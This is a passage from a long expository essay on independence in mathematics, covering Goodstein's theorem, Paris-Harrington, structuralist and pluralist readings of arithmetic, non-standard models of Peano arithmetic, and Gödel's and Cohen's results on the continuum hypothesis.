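| 41 | 4 | ω² · 2 + ω · 2 + 1 |
| 60 | 5 | ω² · 2 + ω · 2 |
| 83 | 6 | ω² · 2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers on the left grow, but the expressions on the right get smaller. The last is smaller than the one before because ω is larger than 5. Changing the base does not affect the expression, and subtracting 1 always lowers it. No sequence of such expressions can decrease forever, so the original sequence must reach 0.

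The last step uses the ordering up to ε₀ that Gentzen needed to prove PA consistent. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. PA can prove that the sequence starting with any particular number reaches 0, since that takes only a finite computation, but it cannot prove that every such sequence does. Adding consistency statements to PA, however many, would not help, because they are universal sentences, and true universal sentences do not enable PA to prove that programs as slow as this one always finish. The stronger principle that Feferman used in 1962 is enough.

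Goodstein's theorem also shows that mathematicians can sometimes tell whether a program halts on every input, even though no guessing method can settle this in the limit for all programs. A program that takes a number and computes its Goodstein sequence until it reaches 0 halts on every input. PA cannot prove this, but anyone who accepts the longer induction knows that it is true.

Paris and Leo Harrington had found another such theorem in 1977 by modifying a theorem of Frank Ramsey. A simple case of Ramsey's theorem is that any party of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. In general, suppose someone gives each group of n guests one of r colours. If the party is large enough, it includes k guests among whom every group of n has the same colour. PA can prove this for all n, r and k.

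Paris and Harrington numbered the guests 1, 2, 3 and so on, and added the condition that the chosen group must have at least as many guests as the smallest number in it. Guests 3, 8 and 20 meet this condition, but guests 5, 8 and 20 do not, because there are fewer than five of them. As Feferman explains, the modified statement is true because it follows from a version of Ramsey's theorem for infinite sets. But it also implies that PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove it.

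### How often natural problems are independent

Paris and Harrington's theorem looks like ordinary mathematics, but they added its extra condition to get an independent sentence. Logicians later found similar examples for stronger systems. In 2006 Feferman knew of no sentence of this kind, and no universal arithmetical sentence, that mathematicians had conjectured before someone proved it independent.

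The same gap between independent sentences and the ones mathematicians study exists for equations. Matiyasevich and his predecessors proved that every independent universal sentence is equivalent to the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solution. But number theorists usually study equations with two or three unknowns or of low degree. According to Feferman, the general translation needs nine unknowns, or many more if the degree is limited to four.

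Harvey Friedman has spent decades looking for natural-looking finite statements whose proofs need very strong axioms about infinite sets. Feferman agreed that Friedman had found candidates, but denied that they force anyone to accept those axioms as true. Proving one of the statements requires only the assumption that the strong axioms do not prove any false sentence of the form "some program halts". People can accept that assumption without believing that the infinite sets exist.

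Feferman also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis as a possible, though far from obvious, candidate for independence. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC, so a Lean proof need not be a proof in ZFC, but number theorists have not needed that extra strength for comparable theorems. Whether PA can also prove the hypothesis is a separate question.

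Two other long-standing problems also got a proof or disproof in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well algorithms can approximate solutions to hard problems, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. On 24 November the company released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of many-dimensional solids, as Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* None of these three problems turned out to be independent of the usual axioms.

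Three solved problems are weak evidence about those that remain open, which may be harder. Independence is also difficult to discover. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent would also prove the conjecture, so it would be at least as hard to find as some proof of the conjecture from stronger assumptions. Feferman wondered who but a logician would then care whether a particular system could prove it. Still, the record suggests that mathematicians should not treat a problem's difficulty as a sign that it is independent.

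Most mathematics also uses only a small part of the available axioms. Gödel said in his 1951 lecture that 99.9 per cent of the mathematics of the time needed only the first three levels of the hierarchy of sets that begins with sets of whole numbers. Feferman conjectured that all the mathematics scientists currently apply can be carried out in a system no stronger than Peano arithmetic (PA), and he verified this for much of that mathematics.

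In questions about arbitrary infinite sets, by contrast, mathematicians did encounter independence in problems they already cared about. In 1974 Saharon Shelah proved that ZFC cannot settle Whitehead's problem, which asks whether all infinite commutative groups with a certain property have an especially simple structure. Algebraists had worked on it for over twenty years without suspecting that the axioms of set theory might be the obstacle. ZFC also cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, which is older and better known. Neither question is arithmetical, so the argument that an independent universal sentence must be true does not apply to them.

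## The structuralist reading

On the structuralist reading, the independence of a sentence from some axioms shows only that the sentence is true in some structures that satisfy the axioms and false in others. The dispute with the barrier reading is about what follows from this. If people asking whether the sentence is true had one particular structure in mind, their question may still have an answer that the axioms do not determine. Otherwise, there may be nothing left to find out.

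### Groups and parallel lines

Groups are the clearest case in favour of the structuralist reading. A group is any collection of objects with an operation, usually called multiplication, that satisfies three axioms:

1. (xy)z = x(yz) for all x, y and z.
2. There is an object e such that ex = xe = x for every x.
3. For every x there is a y such that xy = yx = e.

These axioms do not settle whether xy = yx for all x and y. The hours on a clock face form a group if "multiplying" means adding hours, and there the order makes no difference. Nine hours after five o'clock and five hours after nine o'clock are both two o'clock. The ways of rearranging three cards also form a group, but there the order matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives BCA, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

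Whether multiplication commutes depends on which group is meant, and nobody considers this a gap in group theory. The answer is easy to find for both the clock and the cards.

Mathematicians took much longer to see Euclid's parallel postulate in this way. In its modern form, it states that through any point not on a given line there is exactly one line that never meets the given one. Hellman and Shapiro explain in *Mathematical Structuralism* that geometry was traditionally about matter and extension, so its axioms were supposed to be truths about the space around us. On that view, the postulate had to be either true or false.

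In the nineteenth century, mathematicians found geometries in which Euclid's parallel postulate fails. Hamkins (2011) recalls in *The set-theoretic multiverse* that these first appeared as simulations within Euclidean geometry. One uses only the points inside a fixed circle, and its "lines" are the circle's diameters and the arcs that meet the circle at right angles. With a suitable definition of distance, Euclid's other axioms hold, but infinitely many lines pass through any point off a given line without meeting that line. The parallel postulate therefore does not follow from the other axioms. On a sphere, where "lines" are great circles such as the equator, there are no parallels, because any two great circles cross. The sphere also violates another of Euclid's axioms, since many great circles pass through both poles.

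Hamkins adds that geometers gradually learned to reason inside the alternatives and came to regard them as real geometries. The old question of how many parallels there are then became two questions. In pure geometry, the answer depends on the structure, as commutativity depends on the group. Finding out which structure fits physical space requires measurement, but first someone has to define a line in physical terms, for example as the path of a light ray.

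The geometries differ in ways that instruments can detect. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry, less than 180 in the geometry of arcs, and more than 180 on a sphere. A triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator can have three right angles. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, mass curves space and time. Astronomers confirmed during the eclipse of 1919 that starlight bends as it passes the Sun, and in Einstein's theory about half of the bending comes from the curvature of space. On the largest scales, measurements of radiation from the early universe fit flat, Euclidean space to within one per cent.

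The independence of the parallel postulate did not prevent any of this. It showed that geometers could not determine the shape of space by proof from the other axioms, and physicists determined it by observation instead.

### Three claims that are often run together

Writers who reject the barrier reading may rely on any of three logically separate claims. One is that Gödel's theorems concern formal systems, not science. Torkel Franzén's remark about a complete theory of "stars, ghosts and cats" is in this spirit. The online essay *Gödel's Theorem* similarly argues that the theorem is about deduction from axioms, which is far from our only source of knowledge and not very common in the sciences.

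This claim is right about the laws of nature, for the reasons Feferman gave against Dyson. But taken literally it goes too far, because the related theorems about lattices and particles rule out general methods that physicists might otherwise have looked for. The claim also leaves open what numbers are and whether every sentence about them is true or false. Franzén himself thought that "finitely many" has a perfectly definite meaning.

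Structuralists claim that mathematics studies structures and that axioms describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* traces the modern debate to a 1965 article by Paul Benacerraf about defining numbers as sets. John von Neumann defined 3 as the set {0, 1, 2}, while Ernst Zermelo defined it as {2}, so 1 is a member of 3 only in von Neumann's version. Both versions give the same arithmetic, so nothing in arithmetic could show which is correct. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets, and that only the position of 3 in the sequence matters.

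His successors disagree about what this sequence is. Michael Resnik treats numbers as positions in a pattern. Stewart Shapiro holds that the structure exists in its own right, whether or not any collection of objects has it. Geoffrey Hellman avoids structures and interprets "2 + 3 = 5" as a statement about every possible system of objects that satisfies the axioms of arithmetic. He also has to assume that such a system is possible. Hellman and Shapiro illustrate why some such assumption is needed by supposing that the universe contains at most 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ objects. No actual system would then satisfy the axioms, so "1 + 1 = 0" would count as true if it meant only that the equation holds in every actual system that satisfies them.

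These philosophers think that independent sentences of arithmetic still have answers. They take the axioms of arithmetic in a strong form, so that all structures satisfying them are isomorphic and each arithmetical sentence has the same truth value in all of them. A structuralist about mathematics can therefore believe that Gödel's sentence G is simply true.

Only the third claim, that an independent question can have different answers in equally good structures, removes the hidden fact. Philosophers call this pluralism, and Picollo and Waxman define it roughly as the view that an area of mathematics has no single true theory but many apparently conflicting ones, each true in its own language. They note that pluralism about geometry has long been mainstream, while pluralism about arithmetic seems at first barely coherent. Koellner (2022) writes in *Truth in Mathematics* that many people have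 nevertheless argued from independence results to pluralism about arithmetic and set theory, following the example of geometry. The mathematician and philosopher Joel David Hamkins is a leading pluralist about sets, including the continuum hypothesis, and he extends his doubts to the natural numbers.

### Axioms for one structure and axioms for many

Whether the example of geometry carries over depends on what the axioms are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls group theory "algebraic" because its axioms are meant to cover many different structures. The theory is useful because a theorem proved from its three axioms holds for all of them, including clock arithmetic, card shuffles and the symmetries of crystals. The encyclopedia calls arithmetic "non-algebraic" because its axioms are meant to describe one structure.

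"One structure" here means one up to isomorphism. Two structures are isomorphic if their objects can be paired one to one so that all the relations and operations match. Von Neumann's sequence of sets is isomorphic to Zermelo's, with each set paired with the one in the same position. Axioms are *categorical* if all the structures that satisfy them are isomorphic to each other.

Hellman and Shapiro point out that "axiom" can mean either a condition that defines a type of structure or an assertion that is true or false. In their letters about geometry, David Hilbert treated axioms as conditions, while the logician Gottlob Frege treated them as assertions. Hellman and Shapiro side mainly with Hilbert, but they grant Frege that some axioms must be assertions, because definitions alone cannot establish that any structure exists.

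The condition "xy = yx" is independent of the group axioms. Adding it gives the theory of commutative groups, omitting it gives the wider theory of all groups, and neither choice is a mistake. But axioms meant to describe a structure people already have in mind can omit something true of it. People counted 0, 1, 2 and so on long before anyone wrote axioms for arithmetic, and they normally intend Peano arithmetic (PA) as a description of those numbers. The difficulty for this view is that other structures also satisfy PA's axioms, so something besides the axioms must determine which structure people mean.

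### Numbers that counting never reaches

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) gives the standard way to construct such a structure. The construction adds a name c to the language of PA, and infinitely many axioms: c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any proof of a contradiction from this larger system would be finite, so it would use only finitely many of the added axioms, perhaps those up to c > 1,000. But the ordinary numbers satisfy all of these if c is 1,001, so no contradiction follows. The larger system is therefore consistent, and by the completeness theorem it has a structure, in which c is larger than every ordinary number.

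The rest of the structure follows from the axioms. Every number except 0 has a predecessor, so c − 1, c − 2 and so on exist as well as c + 1 and c + 2. None of them is an ordinary number, because c is finitely many steps from each and would then be ordinary too. So c belongs to a block that extends endlessly in both directions, like the integers. The number c + c lies in a higher block, since it exceeds every number in c's block. Half of c, rounded down if necessary, lies in a lower one. The midpoint of two numbers in different blocks, rounded down if necessary, lies in a block between theirs.

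There is thus no first or last block after the ordinary numbers, and between any two blocks there is another. A structure is countable if its objects can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on from outside. *Nonstandard free groups* (2026) states that all countable non-standard structures share this ordering. They can still differ in how their numbers add and multiply. According to *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), there are as many different countable structures of this kind as real numbers.

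PA's induction axioms do not exclude the extra numbers, because they apply only to properties that PA's language can express, and being an ordinary number is not one of them. Zero is ordinary, and so is the successor of any ordinary number. If some formula were true of exactly the ordinary numbers in the structure with c, the induction axiom for that formula would imply that every number in the structure is ordinary, but c is not.

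### A machine that halts at no ordinary time

Non-standard numbers pose the hardest test for the structuralist reading. The test involves a machine that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, like the one Yedidia and Aaronson described for ZFC. If PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces another consistent theory, which Aaronson calls a "self-hating theory" in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*. By the completeness theorem, some structure satisfies this theory, and the machine "halts" in that structure.

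It does so after a non-standard number of steps, X. In Aaronson's account, the axioms imply that X is greater than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ and has a successor, X + 1, but they never give its value as an ordinary number. A clock that ticked once per step and ran forever would pass every ordinary number without reaching X.

The "proof" of 0 = 1 that the machine finds in this structure is also peculiar, because it must use an axiom of non-standard length, which nobody could write down. PA proves that each finite part of its own list of axioms is consistent. *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* (Hamkins, 2018) derives this result from a theorem by Andrzej Mostowski. Everything PA proves holds in all its structures, so the supposed proof cannot use only axioms from a finite part of the list.

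A program's output can also depend on the structure. The set theorist Hugh Woodin discovered a program that can print any finite list of numbers, given the right structure, and Hamkins has simplified the proof. A reduced version of the program works as follows.

1. The program searches through all proofs in PA for one whose conclusion is "this program does not print the list s", for some finite list s.
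2. If it finds such a proof, it prints that s and stops.

Suppose the search succeeds. The program's run is then a finite computation, so PA can prove that the program prints s. But PA also proves that it does not, so PA is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, the program searches forever and prints nothing. In that case, PA cannot prove "this program does not print s" for any list s, so for every s there is a structure in which the program prints s.

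Woodin used the full version of the program to raise a question about free will. Someone can announce that the program will predict your choices, wait for you to write down any list of numbers, and then find a structure in which the program prints exactly those numbers. If you add more numbers to the list, there is a larger structure in which the program prints those too. But if PA is consistent, the program would never print anything on an actual computer.

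These examples show where the comparison with geometry fails. Different geometries predict different angles, so a measurement can favour one over another. All the structures for PA agree about every step a clock can reach, because PA proves the result of each finite computation, so no observation of a machine can distinguish the ordinary numbers from the others. The structures disagree only about whether something "ever" happens, and the question is whether "ever" has a definite meaning.

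### A dilemma about "ever"

Someone who favours the structuralist reading has to decide whether the structure with X is as good as the ordinary numbers.

Most people would say that the structure misdescribes the machine, because a machine that halts only after X steps does not halt in any sense an engineer would recognise. But then "the machine never halts" is true, and PA does not prove it. By the same reasoning, for every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there are truths that the system cannot prove. This restores the barrier reading's premise that arithmetical facts go beyond what any given system proves, but not its conclusion that nobody can know these facts. Anyone who accepts PA as true already has a good reason to think the machine will never halt.

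The alternative is to treat both structures as equally good. "PA is consistent" then has no definite truth value. Consistency means that no finite sequence of formulas is a proof of 0 = 1, and if the structure with X is as good as any other, a "sequence" of X lines can be called finite just as legitimately as a sequence of ten. "Finite", "proof" and "formula" therefore become indefinite too. This is awkward for pluralists, because they begin with the fact that some sentence is independent, meaning that neither it nor its negation has a proof. The philosopher Hartry Field wrote in an email discussion among logicians that "formally undecidable" would itself become indeterminate, although he doubted that this mattered in the end.

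Every structure that satisfies Peano arithmetic (PA) begins with a copy of the ordinary natural numbers. A proof that fits in a book is therefore a proof in all of these structures, and a program that halts after 500 steps halts in all of them. Only claims that something never happens, or that no proof exists, can be indefinite.

The same email discussion tested the idea on Goldbach's conjecture. Charles Silver argued that if someone proved the conjecture independent of PA, it would have to be true. Field answered that this holds only if "natural number" is determinate, because even if every ordinary even number satisfies the conjecture, some non-standard one may not. Simpson (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, objected that a proof of independence would itself give a uniform proof of all the instances, and asked why this would not be enough.

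Simpson is right if the independence has been proved in a theory that we accept. That theory would then also prove Goldbach's conjecture, so the conjecture would hold in all the theory's models, including the non-standard ones. In *Simpson's query on my response to Silver*, Field explained that his hypothesis, which he defended as coherent but did not endorse, concerned the strongest theory we accept and not PA alone. On this hypothesis, "finite" and "natural number" are only as definite as that theory makes them. Goldbach's conjecture could lack a definite truth value if it were independent of even that theory, but nobody could prove its independence within the theory.

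Field thinks indeterminacy is compatible with ordinary logic. In *Simpson query*, he compares indeterminacy with vagueness. If George is a borderline case of baldness, "George is bald or George is not bald" is still true, but it is not determinate which half is true. Similarly, a pluralist can accept that the machine either halts or never halts, but deny that either alternative is determinately true.

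### Dedekind's theorem

Richard Dedekind's axioms of 1888 seem to rule out non-standard numbers, though he published them long before anyone knew about such numbers. They include a stronger form of induction, under which *any* collection that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members contains every number. Logicians call this axiom second-order because it is about all collections of numbers, not just about numbers.

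*Nonstandard Axiomatic Semantics* (2026) shows how Dedekind's axiom rules out a non-standard structure, which it credits to Thoralf Skolem, in which an extra block of numbers follows the ordinary ones. The axiom requires any collection that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members to contain every number in the structure. The ordinary numbers form such a collection but leave out the extra block, so the structure does not satisfy the axiom. PA cannot exclude non-standard numbers in this way because no formula of PA defines the collection of ordinary numbers.

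Dedekind also proved that his axioms are categorical, meaning that any two structures that satisfy them are isomorphic. Given two such structures, we can pair the zero of one with the zero of the other, and whenever two objects are partners, pair their successors too. In each structure, the objects with exactly one partner form a collection that contains zero and the successor of each of its members. By the second-order axiom, that collection is the whole structure, so every object has exactly one partner. Sums and products also match, because they are defined step by step from successors. Each arithmetical sentence is therefore true in all structures that satisfy the axioms or false in all of them.

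This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because no machine can list everything that follows from second-order axioms. If one could, it would eventually list every arithmetical sentence or its negation, and arithmetic would have a complete formal system. The logician Jouko Väänänen, whom Wolchover interviewed, treats this as a general trade-off in which more expressive logics have weaker methods of proof. He says incompleteness can be "pushed from place to place" but never disappears.

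Dedekind's theorem suggests a more modest aim for physicists who want a final theory. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called a theory descriptively complete if it captures exactly the intended structures, whether or not anyone can derive all its consequences. *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics* (Tulenheimo, 2008) suggests that a theory of everything could aim for a categorical description of the universe instead of a mechanical list of all truths about it. Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a description.

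The main objection is that the second-order axiom assumes what it is supposed to explain. It applies to "any collection", so it fixes the numbers only if there is already a definite range of collections. If that range left out the collection of ordinary numbers, the axiom would not exclude the non-standard ones. In the 2011 article, Hamkins observes that ZFC proves the natural numbers are unique, yet different structures that satisfy ZFC can contain different "natural numbers" and differ in which arithmetical sentences are true. Each structure satisfies the uniqueness theorem when "all collections" means all the collections in that structure. Hamkins finds it odd that our confidence in 0, 1, 2 and so on should rest on the much less clear idea of all sets of numbers.

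One response is to state induction without mentioning sets. Charles Parsons, another structuralist, proposed an open-ended commitment to apply induction to any property that anyone can express, including in vocabulary not yet invented. Two speakers who understand each other's number words can then use Dedekind's pairing to show that their numbers match. Hamkins's objection to Donald Martin's similar argument about sets applies here too. To compare their numbers, the speakers need a common language for talking about both structures at once, and a pluralist may doubt that they have one. Parsons's proposal does show that two people cannot easily discover that they mean different things by "number", since doing so would require the same common language.

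### Field's appeal to physical time

Field looked for something outside mathematics that could fix the meaning of "finite". Franzén (1998), in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, sets out the proposal. Take sets of events that have an earliest and a latest member and in which any two events are at least one second apart. Suppose that nature meets two conditions:

- Such sets can have any finite number of events, however large.
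- No such set is infinite.

We can then define "there are finitely many As" to mean that each A can be paired with a different event in some set of this kind. For example, we can pair five planets with five successive ticks of a clock. We cannot pair the whole sequence 0, 1, 2, … with ticks between a first and a last tick, because any interval between two events contains only finitely many ticks.

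The definition needs both conditions. If time ended after 10¹⁰⁰ seconds, a finite collection with more than 10¹⁰⁰ members would have too few events to pair with. If infinitely many seconds could pass between two events, some infinite collections would count as finite. When both conditions hold, the definition rules out the structure with X as a description of a real machine. A machine taking one step per second cannot take X steps, because no set of ticks with a first and a last contains that many.

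Franzén objected that the two conditions already use "finite". Someone who thinks "finite" is indefinite will think the same of "finite set of events", even if "event" and "second" are definite. They can accept that Field's definition gives the right result on each interpretation of "finite" and still deny that any one interpretation is correct. Franzén did not share this doubt, but argued that appealing to physical time cannot remove it.

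In *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, Field (1998) agreed that he could not persuade someone who already believed that "finite" was indeterminate. He was writing for people who, like almost everybody, think it is determinate but wonder how it could be. Our use of the word seems to consist of the sentences we accept, and those sentences are also true in non-standard structures. If Field is right, the connection between our words and physical time rules those structures out. His proposal should therefore be judged as an explanation of how "finite" could be definite.

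Field's explanation has the strange consequence that the meaning of arithmetic depends on cosmology. Nobody knows whether time will end, and Field concedes that if his physical assumptions fail, we may have to accept that "finite" is radically indeterminate. But it is hard to believe that astronomers could discover that Goldbach's conjecture has no definite truth value. Hellman and Shapiro insist that no philosophy of mathematics should depend on contingent facts such as the number of physical objects, and how long time lasts is also contingent. Field could avoid some of these problems by appealing to possible events instead of actual ones, but he would then have to explain how our words connect with events that never happen.

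### Hamkins on the natural numbers

Hamkins accepts that "finite" may have no absolute meaning. In *Joel David Hamkins on Puzzles of Reality and Infinity*, an episode of the podcast Mindscape, he called the "and so on" in "0, 1, 2, 3, and so on" hopelessly vague. His 2018 article describes a universe of numbers that is never finished, in which larger numbers appear in stages and arithmetical facts depend on how the universe grows. For example, the next number Woodin's program prints may be even if the universe grows one way and odd if it grows another.

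He has also questioned whether the natural numbers being completely definite implies that every sentence about them is definitely true or false, as people usually assume without argument. Hamkins and Yang (2025), in *Satisfaction is not absolute*, proved that two structures for set theory can have exactly the same natural numbers, with the same addition and multiplication, and still differ on which arithmetical sentences are true of them. They conclude that the definiteness of arithmetical truth is an extra assumption.

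This result is less alarming than it sounds, because it does not affect Goldbach's conjecture or the consistency of PA. The truth of a sentence in a structure depends on the truth of its parts. For any sentence that a person could write out, the numbers therefore determine its truth value in a finite number of steps, and two structures with the same numbers must agree on it. The disagreements in *Satisfaction is not absolute* have to involve "sentences" of non-standard length.

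Chow (2017), in *Hamkins's multiverse and ultrafinitism*, finds it unclear what Hamkins can mean by asking whether we have an "absolute" concept of the finite if we are supposed to be unsure what "finite" means. The same difficulty affects the evidence for pluralism about arithmetic. To show that non-standard structures exist, logicians rely on the fact that a proof uses only finitely many axioms, and they call a number non-standard because it lies beyond all the ordinary ones. This argument gives no reason to regard the non-standard structures as equals of the ordinary numbers, because it describes them from the start as additions to those numbers. Its reliance on "finite" does not prove that the word is definite, however, since one can use a vague word to argue that it is vague.

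Hamkins's 2018 article contains another reason to treat them unequally. He considers the philosopher Penelope Maddy's proposal that set theorists prefer theories that allow as many mathematical possibilities as they can. Applied straightforwardly to arithmetic, this rule favours structures in which as many programs as possible halt. All of these structures make "PA is inconsistent" true, which hardly anyone would want. Hamkins suggests that set theorists might instead prefer structures in which as few programs as possible halt, because a shorter structure is closer to the standard one. The ordinary numbers are the shortest, since every other structure for PA contains a copy of them and adds more.

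Hamkins's case against a single structure of natural numbers rests partly on his 2011 prediction that mathematicians would eventually find a method for arithmetic comparable to forcing. Forcing lets set theorists change a structure for set theory in a flexible and controlled way, and Hamkins attributes much of the doubt about a single universe of sets to their experience with it. He expected a comparable method to weaken confidence in a single structure of natural numbers. Woodin's program gives some of this flexibility, but only by adding numbers that counting up from zero never reaches. Forcing leaves the natural numbers of a structure unchanged, so no one can dismiss the alternatives it produces for containing extra numbers.

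## The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis (CH) is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Paul Cohen invented forcing in 1963 to address CH. His result and an earlier one of Gödel's together show that ZFC neither proves nor refutes it. Set theorists still disagree about whether CH has a definite truth value.

### Sizes of infinite sets

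Two sets have the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. There are as many even numbers as natural numbers, because each n pairs with 2n. A set is countable if one can list its members as first, second, third and so on. The fractions are countable, and in 1874 Georg Cantor showed that so are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, such as √2. He also showed that the real numbers are not countable.

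His simpler proof of 1891, the diagonal argument, uses infinite rows of 0s and 1s. Each row describes a set of natural numbers, with a 1 in column n if n belongs to the set. Suppose that someone claims to have listed every such row, and that the list begins like this:

| Set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Primes | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | … |
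| All numbers | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | … |
| Odd numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | … |

The diagonal is 1, 0, 1, 1, and changing every digit gives 0, 1, 0, 0. The new row differs from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second column, and so on, so it is not on the list. Therefore, no list can contain every set of natural numbers. There are exactly as many real numbers as sets of natural numbers, since each can be converted into the other using binary digits, and set theorists often treat the two as interchangeable.

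Mathematicians write ℵ₀ for the size of the natural numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger size and ℵ₂ for the one after that. The set of real numbers is called the continuum, and the diagonal argument shows that its size is at least ℵ₁. The continuum hypothesis (CH), which Cantor proposed in 1878, states that its size is exactly ℵ₁, or equivalently that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the continuum. David Hilbert put CH first on his list of open problems in 1900.

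Any counterexample to the continuum hypothesis would have to be a set that is very hard to describe, because the hypothesis holds for simple sets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* explains, mathematicians proved early on that every infinite closed set (one that contains all its limit points) is either countable or as large as the continuum. Mikhail Suslin extended this result to a much wider class of sets.

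### Gödel's constructible sets

Gödel proved in 1938 that ZFC does not refute CH, provided that ZFC is consistent. His proof uses a structure called L, which he built in stages. Set theorists usually picture each stage of the full universe as containing every possible collection of sets from earlier stages, whereas a stage of L contains only the collections that a formula can define from sets already built. The set of even numbers enters L soon after the numbers themselves, because a short formula defines it. A set of numbers chosen by infinitely many coin tosses might never enter. The stages continue beyond the finite ones, with one for every infinite ordinal.

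Gödel checked that L satisfies all the axioms of ZFC. CH holds in L for the following reason:

1. A formula is a finite text and can mention only finitely many of the sets already built. So if a stage contains countably many sets, the next stage adds only countably many more.
2. Any set of natural numbers that enters L does so at a stage with only countably many stages before it. Gödel proved this by taking a set that seems to enter later and finding a countable miniature of L that contains it. The miniature turns out to be an early stage of L.
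3. There are ℵ₁ stages of this kind.
4. L therefore contains at most ℵ₁ × ℵ₀ sets of natural numbers, and ℵ₁ × ℵ₀ = ℵ₁.

If ZFC refuted CH, CH would be false in L, so ZFC does not refute it.

One could settle CH by adopting the axiom that every set belongs to L, written V = L, but few set theorists accept it. In *Martin's Maximum++ implies Woodin's Axiom (∗)*, Asperó and Schindler (2019) report that critics find the axiom too minimal, and that by a theorem of Dana Scott, L cannot contain measurable cardinals, a kind of very large infinite set.

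### Cohen's forcing

Cohen proved the other half, that if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove CH. He needed a structure with more than ℵ₁ real numbers, which he built by adding new real numbers to an existing structure. In *A beginner's guide to forcing*, Chow (2007) compares this to how algebraists enlarge a number system by adjoining one new element.

The construction starts with a countable structure M that satisfies ZFC. M can be countable even though ZFC proves the real numbers uncountable, because "uncountable in M" means only that M contains no list of its real numbers. Such a list exists outside M. Many real numbers are therefore missing from M, and these are the ones Cohen could add.

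He added them all at once, as a table F of 0s and 1s. The table has a column for each natural number and a row for each member of the set that serves as ℵ₂ in M. Each row describes a set of natural numbers, which counts as a real number. M[F] is the structure that results from adding F to M, along with everything that one can build from F and the sets in M. CH is false in M[F] if M[F] satisfies ZFC, the rows are all different, and the ℵ₂ of M is still ℵ₂ in M[F].

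A badly chosen table could have a row that encodes a way of counting everything in M, and the enlarged structure would then violate the axioms. Cohen avoided this by describing F through conditions. Each condition fills in finitely many cells, for example a 1 in row 5, column 0, and a 0 in row 9, column 3.

One requirement is that rows 5 and 9 differ. Any condition fills only finitely many cells, so some column is still blank in both rows, and we can put a 0 in one and a 1 in the other. Cohen chose a table that meets every requirement of this type that M can define, meaning every one that can still be met no matter which finitely many cells are already filled. Such a table exists because M is countable, so one can list the requirements and meet them one at a time, filling in finitely many more cells each time. The same reasoning makes each row differ from every real number in M, so all the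 rows are new.

A condition "forces" a sentence if the sentence is true in M[F] for every such table F that agrees with the condition. Cohen proved that each sentence true in M[F] is forced by some condition in F, and that the conditions forcing a given sentence can be defined within M. He used these two results to verify that M[F] satisfies ZFC.

He still had to check that no infinite sizes collapse. M[F] contains new lists as well as new real numbers, and a new list might include every member of M's ℵ₁. That set would then be countable in M[F], the old ℵ₂ would no longer be the second uncountable size, and CH might still hold. Han and van Doorn (2019), in *A formalization of forcing and the unprovability of the continuum hypothesis*, call this check the technical heart of the proof.

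Suppose that f is a list in M[F] of members of M's ℵ₁. M does not contain f, but the candidates for each entry, which are the values that some condition forces, can be determined within M. Two conditions that force different values for the same entry must contradict each other by filling some cell differently. Any collection of Cohen's conditions in which every two contradict each other is countable, so there are only countably many candidates for each entry, and countably many in all. These candidates form a set in M. Since ℵ₁ is uncountable in M, that set omits some members of ℵ₁, and so does f. A similar argument shows that ℵ₂ and every larger size are also preserved.

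CH is therefore false in M[F]. Larger tables can give the continuum size ℵ₁₅₅ or many other sizes. Forcing can also make CH true, by adding a pairing between ℵ₁ and the real numbers. The conditions are then countable pieces of the pairing instead of finite ones, which ensures that forcing adds no new real numbers that the pairing would leave out. Hamkins (2012) notes in *Is the dream solution of the continuum hypothesis attainable?* that one can force either CH or its negation over any structure for set theory.

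The proof is long enough that verifying it by computer was an open challenge for years. Han and van Doorn (2020), in *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, checked both halves in Lean.

### How CH differs from Gödel's sentences

If Gödel's sentence G is independent of a consistent system, then G is true. We can't draw the same conclusion about CH from its independence, because CH is a statement about all sets of real numbers, not an arithmetical sentence, and no finite computation could produce a counterexample to it.

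Arithmetic cannot help settle CH, even indirectly. Suppose ZFC together with CH proved some arithmetical sentence A. Any structure for ZFC contains its own version of L, in which CH and therefore A are true. That version of L has the same natural numbers as the full structure, so A is true there too. Since this holds for every structure for ZFC, the completeness theorem implies that ZFC proves A without CH. Forcing does not change the natural numbers either, so the same argument works for the negation of CH. Neither CH nor its negation therefore settles any question about whether a program halts or an equation has a whole-number solution, unless ZFC already does.

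People have reasons to believe that ZFC is consistent even without a proof, but they have no comparable reasons to believe CH. Wolchover, for example, writes that she has no intuition about whether CH is true.

### Gödel's search for new axioms

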